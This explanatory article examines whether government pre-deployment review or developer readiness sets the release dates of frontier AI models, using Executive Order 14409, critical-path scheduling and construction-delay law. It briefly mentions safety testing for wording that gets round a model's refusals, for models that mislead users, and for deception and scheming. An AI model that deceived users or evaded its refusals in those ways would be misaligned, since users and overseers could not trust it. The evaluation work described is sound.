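# Review time or readiness: what sets the release date of a frontier AI model

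## From trained model to public release: the steps and the reviewers

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend months training one, then offer it to the public through a chat application and a programming interface. Between training and release come weeks or months of testing, repair and preparation, and in recent years governments and private evaluators have done part of the testing. When a model comes out later than expected, as several American models did in 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the cause may be a government review, a developer that was not ready, or both.

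### The developer's own work

A developer first tests the trained model's capabilities and safety. Capability tests measure what the model can do, from writing software to abilities that worry security officials, such as finding exploitable flaws in other people's programs or helping someone make a biological weapon. Safety tests measure how the model behaves, including whether it goes along with harmful requests, whether clever wording gets round its refusals, and whether it misleads its user. Testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release is called pre-deployment evaluation, whoever does it.

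The developer uses the results to decide how much protection the model needs. Safeguards include further training to refuse certain requests, separate programs that filter inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts for misuse. The developer doesn't know how well a safeguard works until people have tried to break it, so it has them try, fixes the weaknesses they find, and tests again. This is probably the hardest part of the schedule to forecast, because no one knows beforehand how many rounds it will take.

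Serving a model to millions of users takes large numbers of the same specialised chips that the developer wants for training and for its existing products, so a model that is finished and well guarded can still have to wait for enough chips. For the launch, the developer also has to set prices, write documentation, prepare customer support, make arrangements with the cloud companies that resell the model, and produce the system card, a published report on the tests and their results.

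Many of these steps can happen at the same time. Developers can run capability and safety tests at once on separate copies of the model, and can begin testing intermediate versions before training ends. Staff can find chips and prepare price lists while others test the model's knowledge of pathogens. But some steps have to wait for others. Testers cannot attack a safeguard until it has been built, and a system card cannot include results from a test that is still running. If the developer retrains the model after a test, the result describes a slightly different model from the one the public will get, and someone must decide whether to repeat the test.

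Outside reviewers face the same problem. If they get an early version, they can work while the developer is still busy, but the model they test is unfinished. Testing the final version gives a cleaner result, but by then the developer has less left to do, so the review is more likely to hold up the release.

### The outside testers

The US government's testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Documents from the first half of 2026 use its previous name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security,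 for example in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed such agreements first. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with agreements that also cover testing before and after deployment, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These later agreements were announced on 5 May 2026 and allow testing in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

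That is a lot of work for a small office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to the White House's science adviser and to the National Cyber Director. The small budget and the lack of published research matter most for release dates, because a reviewer with few staff and several large clients may build up a queue, and outsiders cannot easily see how long it is if the reviewer publishes nothing.

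The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which the UK government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It too tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Private evaluators do similar work by arrangement with the companies. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive or scheme. A private evaluator has no legal power over a release date, but it can affect one if the developer has promised to wait for its findings.

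### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Section 3, which covers releases, gave a group of departments and agencies sixty days to produce two things. One was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials.

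The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was covered. The developer could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with the government, with the security of critical infrastructure in mind. Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

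The 30-day window is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. The window ends when the model is released to trusted partners, not to the public, though press accounts often shorten this to "before release". The order therefore envisages a staged release, first to a few approved users and later to the public, but it doesn't set the length of time between the two. It also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, and the 30 days don't include the wait for that decision. There is no provision for what happens if the government is still testing on day 30, and on paper the developer may go ahead.

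Some people doubt that the system is as voluntary as it is on paper. Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in the full title of *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reported a lasting fear in industry that the system will become mandatory. Bills in Congress would make some pre-deployment evaluation compulsory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a different complaint, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake.

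The 30-day period came out of a dispute over its length. According to BGR, the draft of May 2026 allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, raised concerns. Twelve days later he signed the version with 30 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, called the change a minor win for the industry and thought the rest of the order was substantially unchanged. In its account, BGR does not link any of the three figures to how long it takes to test a model.

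The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House did not release it publicly. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Although the thresholds are classified, the framework itself is not. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration still had no plan to publish it, which left much of the industry unsure which models it covers and who the trusted partners are. Outsiders know about its contents only from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described limits on employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, storage in high-security environments, detailed logs of who uses it, and a review by officials from several parts of the administration.

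In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the administration to publish its AI review framework, but it did not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings. The administration later declined to hand over key documents even after reaching an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

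### Review time, readiness and requirement time

Judging whether a review of this kind delays a release requires distinguishing review time from readiness. Review time is the number of days from when a reviewer can start on a product until the reviewer finishes, including any wait in a queue. Readiness means that the developer's own tests, safeguards, computing capacity and launch preparations are complete.

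A café owner needs a hygiene inspection before opening. The kitchen is ready to inspect on 1 March, but the inspector is busy, comes on the 18th and signs the certificate on the 21st. Review time is twenty days, including seventeen in the queue. If the tables and the coffee machine arrive on the 28th, the café opens that day. This opening is developer-limited, because finishing the review earlier would not have brought it forward. If they arrive on the 10th instead, the owner waits eleven days for the certificate and opens on the 21st. That opening is regulator-limited, because it would have come earlier if the review had ended earlier.

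If the hygiene code requires a second sink that the owner would not otherwise have bought, and the plumber needs six days to fit it, those six days are requirement time. Requirement time is the days a developer spends producing evidence or changes that it would not have produced without the rule. The rule caused those six days, but they are easy to misclassify. They do not count as review time, because the inspector was not working on them, and on a calendar they look like the owner's own delay.

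The Congressional Research Service expects that companies joining the framework may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (staged attacks on the model), and answering them takes work. Whether that work counts as time spent meeting requirements depends on what the company would have done anyway. This is hard to establish from outside, since most large developers already test for dangerous cyber abilities voluntarily.

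### The dispute

Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, made the critics' case in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* while the administration was still considering an order. He argued that companies often develop models in months, while federal review is slower and less flexible. His example is the Federal Aviation Administration, whose safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. He said compulsory approval would therefore bring delay, uncertainty and cost, and would also turn technical decisions into political ones and leave foreign developers free to carry on.

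Speed is a worry because, for a developer that releases a new model every four months, 30 days of pure waiting would take up a quarter of the cycle, and 90 days would take up three quarters. The aircraft figure of five to nine years is weaker evidence than it looks, because it does not separate the time the agency spent reviewing from the time the manufacturer spent finishing the aircraft. Castro is also arguing against a compulsory permit, which the June order disclaims. He supports voluntary testing, wants Congress to give CAISI more money for it, and observes that the major developers have generally not objected to government access.

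The reply to the critics is that developers are often not ready to release anyway. If a company is still repairing safeguards or looking for chips during the 30 days, the review does not delay the release. This is an empirical claim that could be true of one release and false of the next. It also doesn't account for companies that are unready because of the rule, as the café owner was with the sink. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service lists among the order's possible weaknesses that the review may be too short to find the risks.

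The answer matters because different kinds of delay need different remedies. If most releases are regulator-limited, then a lower ceiling on review time, more testers at CAISSI or an earlier start would each bring models out sooner, and the choice between 14, 30 and 90 days affects release dates. If most are developer-limited, cutting the window from 30 days to 14 would give up 16 days of testing without bringing those releases forward, and additional checks would cause little delay. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors, and concedes that this would add time. How much later a model would come out depends on whether its developer was waiting for the review to finish.

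Changing the length of the review does little about requirement time. It helps to ask for less, or to tell developers early and exactly what evidence the reviewer will want. An unpublished framework is a poor start, because companies that never saw it cannot prepare for it, and those that did see it are not much better placed. A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reports that by September they were essentially relying on memory.

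## How review time and readiness combine to set a release date

The café could open only once it had both its tables and its certificate, so it opened on the later of the two dates. The release of an AI model works the same way, and a short formula gives the number of days a review costs. It counts days from the end of training and needs five numbers:

- D is the day the developer is ready to release.
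- A is the day the reviewer gets a model it can test.
- W is the number of days the model then waits in the reviewer's queue.
- V is the number of days the reviewer spends working on it.
- C is the number of days of clock stops, when the reviewer is waiting for the developer, for example for an answer or a repair.

The review ends on day A + W + V + C. If the developer waits for it to end, then:

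Release day = the later of D and (A + W + V + C)

W and V together make up review time. A clock stop delays the end of the review but doesn't count as review time, because the reviewer is waiting for the developer.

### Three versions of one release

Suppose a developer will be ready to release a model on day 45. It hands over a testable version on day 20, the model waits two days in the queue, and testing takes 14 days with no clock stops. The review ends on day 36, and the model comes out on day 45, as it would have without a review. The table compares this case with a longer queue and with a later handover.

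| | D | A | W | V | Review ends | Release | Days the review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early handover, short queue | 45 | 20 | 2 | 14 | 36 | 45 | 0 |
| Early handover, long queue | 45 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 54 | 54 | 9 |
| Late handover, short queue | 45 | 45 | 2 | 14 | 61 | 61 | 16 |

The long queue adds 18 days of waiting but delays the release by only nine, because the review had nine days to spare. With the late handover, the reviewer is as fast as in the case with no delay, but the developer keeps the model until it is ready, so all 16 days of review come after that. Review time alone is therefore a poor guide to delay, since the 34-day review delays the release by nine days and the 16-day review after a late handover delays it by 16. A 16-day review causes no delay if the handover happens by day 29, and each day the handover slips past that delays the release by a day.

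The same arithmetic applies to the windows of 14, 30 and 90 days that BGR described in the dispute over Executive Order 14409. Suppose the government uses the whole window and the developer is ready to release the model to its trusted partners on day 45. If the government gets the model on day 20, the three windows delay that release by 0, 5 and 65 days. If it gets the model on day 45, the delays are 14, 30 and 90 days.

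Under a literal reading of the order's text in the Federal Register, the developer hands over the model on day 15, 30 days before the planned release, so a review that finishes in time doesn't delay the release. The review does delay the release if it overruns, or if the developer has nothing testable by day 15 and has to plan a later date.

### Critical path and slack

Engineers have scheduled projects with this "later of" rule since the 1950s. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) described a method that grew out of work for the chemical company DuPont, on projects with up to 1,600 jobs. A job can start once every job it depends on has finished, so its earliest start is the latest of their finishing dates. The longest chain of jobs from start to finish is the critical path, and any delay on it delays the project.

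*Best Practice 6*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), illustrates the method with the last jobs in building a house. Flooring takes six days. Kitchen cabinets (two days) and laundry-room cabinets (one day) then go in at the same time, followed by plumbing fixtures (three days). The critical path runs through the kitchen cabinets and lasts 11 days. The laundry-room cabinets could start a day late without delaying the finish, so they have one day of slack, which GAO's *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float* calls "total float".

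In the case with the early handover and short queue, the review has nine days of slack and the developer's own work has none. The developer's work is therefore the binding constraint, meaning that shortening it by a day would bring the release forward by a day. This works for up to nine days, because the review ends on day 36 and being ready before then would gain nothing. With the long queue, the review is the binding constraint, and shortening it would bring the release forward by up to nine days.

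The late handover is different because the review cannot start until the developer has finished. A day saved by either side therefore brings the release forward by a day. That makes the release regulator-limited, but the developer could have avoided the whole delay by handing over the model on day 29.

GAO points out that a task can be important without being on the critical path. Testing whether a model helps people build biological weapons matters far more than negotiating with a cloud company, but if the tests finish on day 30 and the negotiations on day 45, the negotiations determine the release date.

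Tasks in a chain also share slack, and GAO's *Float Management* warns that one task can use up the slack a later one needs. Suppose the queue in the first case grows by six days, so the review ends on day 42, still in time. Then the reviewer asks a question that takes the developer five days to answer, and the review ends on day 47, two days late. Neither the longer queue nor the question would have delayed the release alone, so the delay can't be attributed only to the question just because it came last.

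### Adding requirement time

Now suppose a rule makes the developer run 15 days of tests that it would otherwise have skipped. In the first case, readiness moves from day 45 to day 60, and so does the release. The reviewer still gets the model on day 20 and finishes 16 days later, on day 36, so its records show no delay. Measuring the 15-day delay requires comparing the release date with the day the developer would have been ready without the rule.

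Fifteen days of testing can delay readiness by less than 15 days. If a separate team can start the tests six days before the rest of the work ends, the delay is nine days. If the tests require the engineers who are repairing the safeguards, or the chips that other tests are using, the delay may be the full 15 days.

Looking at requirement time and review time separately can also understate the delay they cause together. With both the 15 days of extra tests and the long queue, the developer is ready on day 60 and the review ends on day 54, so the model comes out 15 days later than it would have with neither. Abolishing only the review would save no time. Abolishing only the extra tests would save six days, because the release would then have to wait for the review. Abolishing both would save 15 days, nine more than the two separate savings combined.

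If the reviewer will not start until the extra tests are done, the handover slips from day 20 to day 35, the review ends on day 69, and the combined delay is 24 days. A rule's deadline for evidence, whether before the review starts or only before the release, can matter as much as the amount of evidence it requires.

### When the dates are uncertain

Real schedules are uncertain, especially for repairing safeguards. Suppose a developer has an equal chance of being ready on day 30 or day 60, and the review always ends on day 45. If the developer is ready on day 30, it has to wait until day 45 to release. If it is ready on day 60, the review is already over and it can release that day. The average release date is therefore day 52.5, compared with day 45 without the review. Comparing the developer's average readiness date with the review's end date would miss this delay, because both are day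 45 and a review that finishes before the developer is ready doesn't bring the release forward.

PERT, the US Navy's planning method for the Polaris missile, led to the same mistake because its users usually replaced each uncertain duration with its average before looking for the longest path. The mathematician Ray Fulkerson, then at the RAND Corporation, noticed that the resulting dates were too optimistic, and his *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks* (1962) offered a better estimate.

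*D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling* (Möhring, 2012) gives a short proof that the error is always in the same direction. A project can never finish before the path with the longest average duration does, and it sometimes finishes later because another path has run over. The project's average finish is therefore at least as late as that path's average, and the two are equal only if that path is always the longest.

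For the developer that may be ready on day 30 or day 60, the review is certain not to delay the release only if it ends by day 30. A review ending on day 36 delays the release by six days half the time, or three days on average, even though it ends nine days before the average readiness date. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* found that the error from relying on averages is large when parallel paths have similar averages and vary a lot. This applies to a developer that plans to be ready at about the time the review ends but cannot forecast how long its repairs will take.

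Uncertainty also makes a single release poor evidence of how much a review delays releases. Under the same review, a model might be released on day 45, 15 days after the developer was ready, or on day 60, with no delay from the review.

### When a model fails its review

A failed review adds a cycle of repair, waiting and retesting. Suppose that in the first case the reviewer reports on day 36 that a safeguard doesn't hold. The developer takes 10 days to repair it. After another two-day wait, the reviewer repeats the full 14 days of tests. The second review ends on day 62, so the release is 17 days late. In the formula, W is now 4, V is now 28, and the repair appears as 10 days of clock stops. If the reviewer had spent four days retesting only the repaired safeguard, the release would have come on day 52.

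How much of the delay is due to the review depends on what the developer would otherwise have done about the flaw. If it would have wanted to repair the flaw anyway, the model wasn't properly ready until the repair was finished on day 46, rather than on day 45, and the retest added the other 16 days of delay. If it would have released the model with the flaw, the 10 days of repair count as requirement time, although nine of them ran alongside other work.

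Even a modest chance of failure delays the average release considerably. If one model in three fails each time the reviewer tests it, two-thirds of models still come out on day 45, but the average release moves to day 55. Each failure adds 26 days to the review, and some models fail more than once. All of the extra delay comes from the review, even though the original plan had it finishing nine days before the developer's work, which seemed to be the only possible source of delay. GAO's *Critical Path Management* warns more generally that once planners account for risk, the path most likely to cause delay may not be the one that looked critical.

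If the reviewer got the model earlier, on day 3, the model could fail the review once and still come out on day 45. But three days after training, the model's safeguards are probably unfinished, which makes it more likely to fail.

### Several reviewers

If a second reviewer has to wait for the first, their review times add up, but if both can start at the same time, only the later finish matters. Suppose the second reviewer needs 12 days, including its queue. In sequence, the two reviews end on day 48 and delay the release by three days, while in parallel they end on day 36 and cause no delay.

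In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The administration reportedly dropped the request in October, which lets the two governments test at the same time again instead of one after the other (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

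On 22 September, without waiting for the British institute, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the companies' new models. A developer that doesn't have to wait for a reviewer can leave that reviewer out of the formula. In a voluntary system, putting reviewers in sequence may therefore eliminate a test before release without changing the release date.

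Running reviews in parallel saves time, but each added review lowers the chance that all of them finish on time. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives an example in which each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all finish on time is 36% for two tests and 22% for three. Möhring gives a similar example with durations spread evenly between zero and a maximum. If that maximum is 40 days, one reviewer takes 20 days on average, the slower of two takes about 27, and the slowest of eight takes almost 36. Eight reviewers working in parallel would still finish sooner, on average, than two working in sequence, who would need 40 days.

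These figures don't account for the ways reviewers can interfere with each other's work. The same engineers may have to answer everyone's questions, and a repair made for one reviewer can make another's results out of date. Reviewers who work in sequence can at least test a model that already includes earlier repairs.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula treats readiness and the end of the review as separate dates, but each can move the other. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. That is sensible advice, but following it makes the delay caused by a review harder to see. For example, the developer with the long queue could be ready on day 45 but knows the review will last until day 54. It has no reason to pay for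 overtime, so it lets its own work run to day 54 as well, which schedulers call pacing. An outsider sees both sides finish together and concludes that the review caused no delay, although the release could have come nine days earlier without it.

Reviewers can adjust too. If they know a developer won't be ready for a month, they may put its model at the back of the queue or run more tests. The review then looks slow, but it might have been much quicker if the developer had needed the result sooner.

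A model may also have more than one release date. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). In a staged release, the formula applies to each stage separately, so a review can delay access for the first customers without delaying the public release, or the reverse.

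The most basic problem is that readiness is partly a choice. Kelley and Walker allowed for this in 1959. They gave each job a "normal" duration, at which it costs least, and a "crash" duration, the shortest possible, and let managers choose between them according to what an earlier finish was worth. An AI developer can likewise speed up work by hiring more testers or taking chips from another project. Unlike a builder with fixed plans, it can also largely decide for itself how good its safeguards have to be.

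Anthropic made such a choice publicly on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back its latest model for six weeks to strengthen the safeguards. It might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei wrote that the filters against misuse did not yet meet the standard the company thinks more capable models require. A company with a lower standard could have called the same model ready in November. A government review that ended in December would have delayed that company's release by several weeks but would not have delayed Anthropic's.

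## How to tell which side caused a delay

Working out how long a review delayed a release requires knowing when the developer would have been ready without the review and when the reviewer finished. Outsiders rarely have these dates, and both sides may have reasons to misstate them. Construction lawyers often argue about such dates because an owner can usually deduct a fixed sum for each day the builder is late, and a builder held up by the owner can claim more time and sometimes its costs. The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017) is the guide for British projects. *Forensic Schedule Analysis* (Hoshino, Livengood and Carson, 2011) sets out practice 29R-03 of AACE International, an association of cost engineers.

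### Splitting the days between reviewer and applicant

The simplest method, which the US Food and Drug Administration uses, is to separate the days when the reviewer had to act from the days when the applicant did. This requires a dated log of every submission, question and reply. A slow reviewer takes a long time to answer submissions, while a badly prepared applicant takes a long time to answer questions and repeatedly has submissions rejected.

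A dispute over floodlights shows how much judgement it takes to divide responsibility for a delay. In 1990 the US Marine Corps hired Essex Electro Engineers to make floodlights from government drawings, which turned out to contain errors. Under the contract, the government had to approve both the corrected drawings and a test procedure before Essex tested two prototypes. The two sides exchanged drafts for most of 1991. The government took 48 days to reply that the corrections were on the wrong form, and it insisted on the word "shall" where Essex had written "will". Essex finished the contract 468 days late.

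The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears such disputes, at first charged the government with 89 of those days. It accepted that the government had caused other delays, but awarded nothing for them because Essex had been causing delay at the same time. In *Essex Electro Engineers, Inc. v. Danzig* (2000), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit sent the case back. The judges considered the delays in approving the drawings "inherently apportionable" because submissions and replies had alternated. In *Appeal of Essex Electro Engineers, Inc.* (December 2001), the board charged the government with 245 days on the same evidence.

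Such a split depends on what counts as late. The board allowed the government 30 days to answer each resubmission, so when the government spent 77 days on the revised drawings, the board held it responsible for 47 of them. That method suits a claim for damages, because only unreasonable delay is compensated. For a release date, all 77 days would count, because reasonable review time also delays a release.

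A log also doesn't show whether something else was holding up the product. The board listed 131 days of late government replies about the test procedure but added only 27 of them to its total, because other delays covered much of the same period.

The appeal judges warned of another error that can come from counting each delay separately. Suppose an applicant makes two unrelated mistakes that each cause a 20-day delay. The two delays would have overlapped completely, for a total of 20 days, but a late reply from the reviewer pushes one back so that they run one after the other. Counting them separately attributes 40 days to the applicant, although it would have lost only 20 if the reviewer had been on time. The judges therefore told the board to work out when testing would have begun if the government had replied on time. The board's answer still looks more like a sum of late replies, with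 overlaps removed, than a reconstruction of that date.

### Rebuilding the schedule without the review

In what construction lawyers call the "but for" test, judges ask whether the work would have finished sooner without a given delay. Hoshino and colleagues give the example of a contractor that hires its drywall installer late during a regional drywall shortage. The shortage would have made the work late even if the contractor had hired on time. To apply the test to an AI model, the analyst removes the review from the schedule and checks whether the release date moves.

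Telling which side caused a delay requires the developer's original plan, its later updates and the actual dates of each task, from safeguard tests to chip deliveries. The Society of Construction Law describes six common ways to use such records.

| Method | What the analyst does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Impacted as-planned | Adds the delay to the original plan | Ignores actual progress and changes of plan |
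| Time impact | Adds the delay to the schedule as it stood just before the delay | Ignores what happened afterwards |
| Time slice windows | Measures the slip in each period, usually a month, then looks for its cause | Needs a reliable series of updates |
| As-planned versus as-built windows | Compares planned and actual dates, period by period | Relies on judgement about which tasks were critical |
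| Retrospective longest path | Traces the longest chain of work back from the finish | Can miss that another chain was critical earlier |
| Collapsed as-built ("but for") | Removes the delay from the record of what happened | Shows no saving beyond the next-longest chain |

The Society reports a general view that, when a delay is disputed after the event, it is more reliable to start from the delay and look for its causes than to start from a suspected cause. An analyst who starts by suspecting the review may never check whether the chips had arrived.

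Developers write their own schedules, so they can influence which side appears to have caused a delay. Hoshino and colleagues list ways to create or hide slack, such as adding a wait between two tasks or fixing a start date later than the preceding work requires. They stress that these methods have legitimate uses and don't prove bad intent. A developer could make almost any review appear to set the release date by scheduling a week of launch work after clearance, even if that work didn't need to wait.

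Even with an honest record, an analyst has to choose whether to use hindsight. In one example, a task planned for 21 working days takes 25. After 20 days, the people doing it would have said that one day remained, while anyone who knows the outcome would say five. The analyst needs the one-day estimate to judge whether a developer acted sensibly in booking a launch date, and the five-day figure to establish when the model was ready.

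### Slack, concurrent delay and pacing

Slack causes disputes because either side can use it up. Both guides treat it as shared unless the contract says otherwise, and Hoshino and colleagues describe the usual rule as first come, first served. An owner may use all the slack without penalty, and the builder then pays for the next slip. This rule determines who pays for a delay, but it doesn't establish what caused it. In the earlier example, where a longer queue and then a slow answer made a release two days late, the rule would attribute both days to the developer's answer.

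Two delays are concurrent when they overlap and each would have held up the work on its own. In an example from the Society of Construction Law, a builder's own problem will delay completion from 21 January to 25 February. A few weeks after that problem starts, the owner orders a change that would by itself have delayed completion from 1 to 14 February. Some lawyers would say both caused the delay in those two weeks, since either was enough. Others would say the owner's change caused none of it, because the building was already going to finish after 14 February. The Society recommends the second view but warns that an appeal court might disagree.

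Whether two delays count as concurrent also depends on the length of the periods an analyst uses. If the owner causes a delay in the first week of a month and the builder causes one in the last week, an analyst working month by month may call them concurrent, but an analyst working day by day will not. Accounts of an AI release that give only the month of each setback are likely to make too many delays look concurrent.

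English judges disagree about how to define concurrency. *Thomas Barnes & Sons Plc v Blackburn with Darwen Borough Council* (2022), a Technology and Construction Court case, concerned a new bus station. *Concurrent delay*, by the law firm CMS, explains that steel supports had bent, through no fault of the builder, and the repairs held up the interior work. The builder was also late with the roof. The late roof added no delay beyond what the steel had already caused, but the judge held that the two delays were concurrent for as long as the roof was late, because the interior work could not start until both the steel and the roof were done. He accepted neither expert's account of the critical path.

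The builder was given 119 more days to finish but was paid for only 27 days of delay, according to the consultancy Mosaic Projects' *Concurrent Delays*. Much of its claim for money failed because the roof would have caused the same losses anyway. Mosaic thinks the ruling vindicates the Society's approach, while CMS thinks it departs from that approach. CMS has the better case, because in the Society's own example a delay that starts and ends during a longer one doesn't count.

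The 119-day figure measures how much of the builder's delay was excusable. The 27-day figure comes closer to measuring how much delay the steel added beyond what the roof would have caused anyway. Someone who wants to know how much sooner an AI model would have come out without its review needs the second kind of figure, so finding that the developer had a good excuse isn't enough.

Scottish courts can apportion a concurrent delay between the parties, but English courts refuse to. The parties can also agree in advance who bears such a delay, and CMS's *Court of Appeal upholds concurrent delay exclusion and clarifies prevention principle* (2018) reported that the English Court of Appeal had enforced a clause of this kind. These rules determine how a loss is shared, and an analyst who applies one to a release date should say so.

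A builder that knows the owner's equipment will arrive late may put up the steel frame more slowly. This is called pacing, and it can look to an outsider like two separate delays. Hoshino and colleagues treat it as a single delay, caused by the owner. Before accepting a claim of pacing, they look for an earlier delay on the other side and proof that the builder could have returned to normal speed. A notice written at the time strengthens the claim, but they say such notices are extremely rare.

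In the bus station case, the builder's expert suggested that the builder had been free to pace work that wasn't critical. The judge replied that the builder could not have known how long the steel repairs would take, so it had no reason to ease off on the roof work. An AI developer would face the same objection if the reviewer had given it no end date. A claim of pacing is easier to believe when the review has a fixed window of 30 days.

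### One release, two answers

Suppose a developer plans to be ready to release a model 40 days after training ends. It hands over the model on day 10 and expects a 20-day review to end on day 30. On day 12 the reviewer announces that the model will wait 25 days in a queue, which moves the end of the review to day 55. On day 35 the developer's own testers break a safeguard, and the repair moves readiness from day 40 to day 60. The model comes out on day 60, which is 20 days later than planned.

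A time impact analysis adds each delay to the schedule as it stood when the delay arose. On day 12, the queue moves the expected release from day 40 to day 55, so the reviewer is responsible for 15 days. On day 35, the repair moves the release from day 55 to day 60, so the developer is responsible for 5 days.

A "but for" analysis starts from the finished record and removes the delays instead.

| Delay removed | Developer ready | Review ends | Release |
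|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Queue | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Repair | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Both | 40 | 30 | 40 |

Removing the queue alone saves no days, so on this method the reviewer is responsible for none of the delay. Removing the repair alone saves five days, and removing both saves 20. The other 15 days are concurrent delay, because either the queue or the repair alone would have caused them.

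Both calculations are correct. The time impact analysis measures how far each delay pushed back the release date expected at the time, so it assigns the 15 days to the delay that came first. The "but for" analysis also accounts for the repair, which nobody could foresee on day 12. The Society of Construction Law expects forward-looking and backward-looking assessments to differ in this way. A developer could fairly cite the 15 days when complaining that the reviewer upset its plans. But a shorter queue would not have led to an earlier release, so this release was developer-limited.

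Pacing would change that conclusion. Suppose the developer moved half its safeguards team to another project on day 12 because the review would last until day 55 anyway. At full strength, the team would have finished the repair on day 48. Without the queue, the model would have come out that day, 12 days before its actual release on day 60. Seven of those days came from the wait for the review to end on day 55, and the other five from the developer slowing down too much.

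### The gap between clearance and launch

An outsider without the developer's schedule can at least compare the review's end date with the launch date. A launch the morning after the review suggests that the developer was waiting for it to finish, while a gap of 12 days suggests that the developer still had work to do or preferred a later date.

A long gap between clearance and launch is better evidence of which side caused a delay than a short gap. If the launch came 12 days after clearance, the review could have ended up to 12 days later without delaying it, provided that none of the remaining work depended on the result. If the developer needed four days to add the reviewer's findings to the system card, the review could have ended only up to eight days later.

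A short gap between the end of the review and the release is weaker evidence than a long one, because the developer may have paced its work to finish with the review, or the reviewer may have known the launch date and worked towards it. Executive Order 14409 creates no formal clearance, so outsiders may not know when a review ended unless the developer or the reviewer tells them.

### The same product under different rules

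If a model comes out on day 45 in one country and on day 59 in another that requires a review, the review may have caused the 14-day delay. Checking this requires the submission date as well as the release date in each country, since a company may apply later in a small market. A slow regulator would delay many companies' products, all submitted on time, so if only one company is late, the cause is more likely to be the company.

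However, countries also differ in translation needs, local servers and privacy law, each of which can delay a release. One check is to compare release dates for the same company's products that the testing rule doesn't cover. If those also arrive 10 days later in the second country, only four of the 14 days seem to be due to the review.

Comparing release dates across countries can also miss a delay completely. A company that wants a single worldwide launch will hold the release everywhere until the slowest reviewer finishes. The gap between countries is then zero, even though the review has delayed the release in all of them. The gap also excludes time spent on tests that one country requires and the company completes before launching anywhere.

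### A sudden change in review speed

Review times can change when a reviewer hires more staff, loses its funding or drops out of the process, and the effect on release dates can help show which side caused a delay. Suppose reviews fall from 40 days to 20. If releases then come 20 days sooner after the end of training, the review was holding them up by at least that much. If they come no sooner, developers were probably the limit. If they come six days sooner on average, it could be that every release came six days sooner, or that three in ten came the full 20 days sooner. Telling these apart would require the individual release dates.

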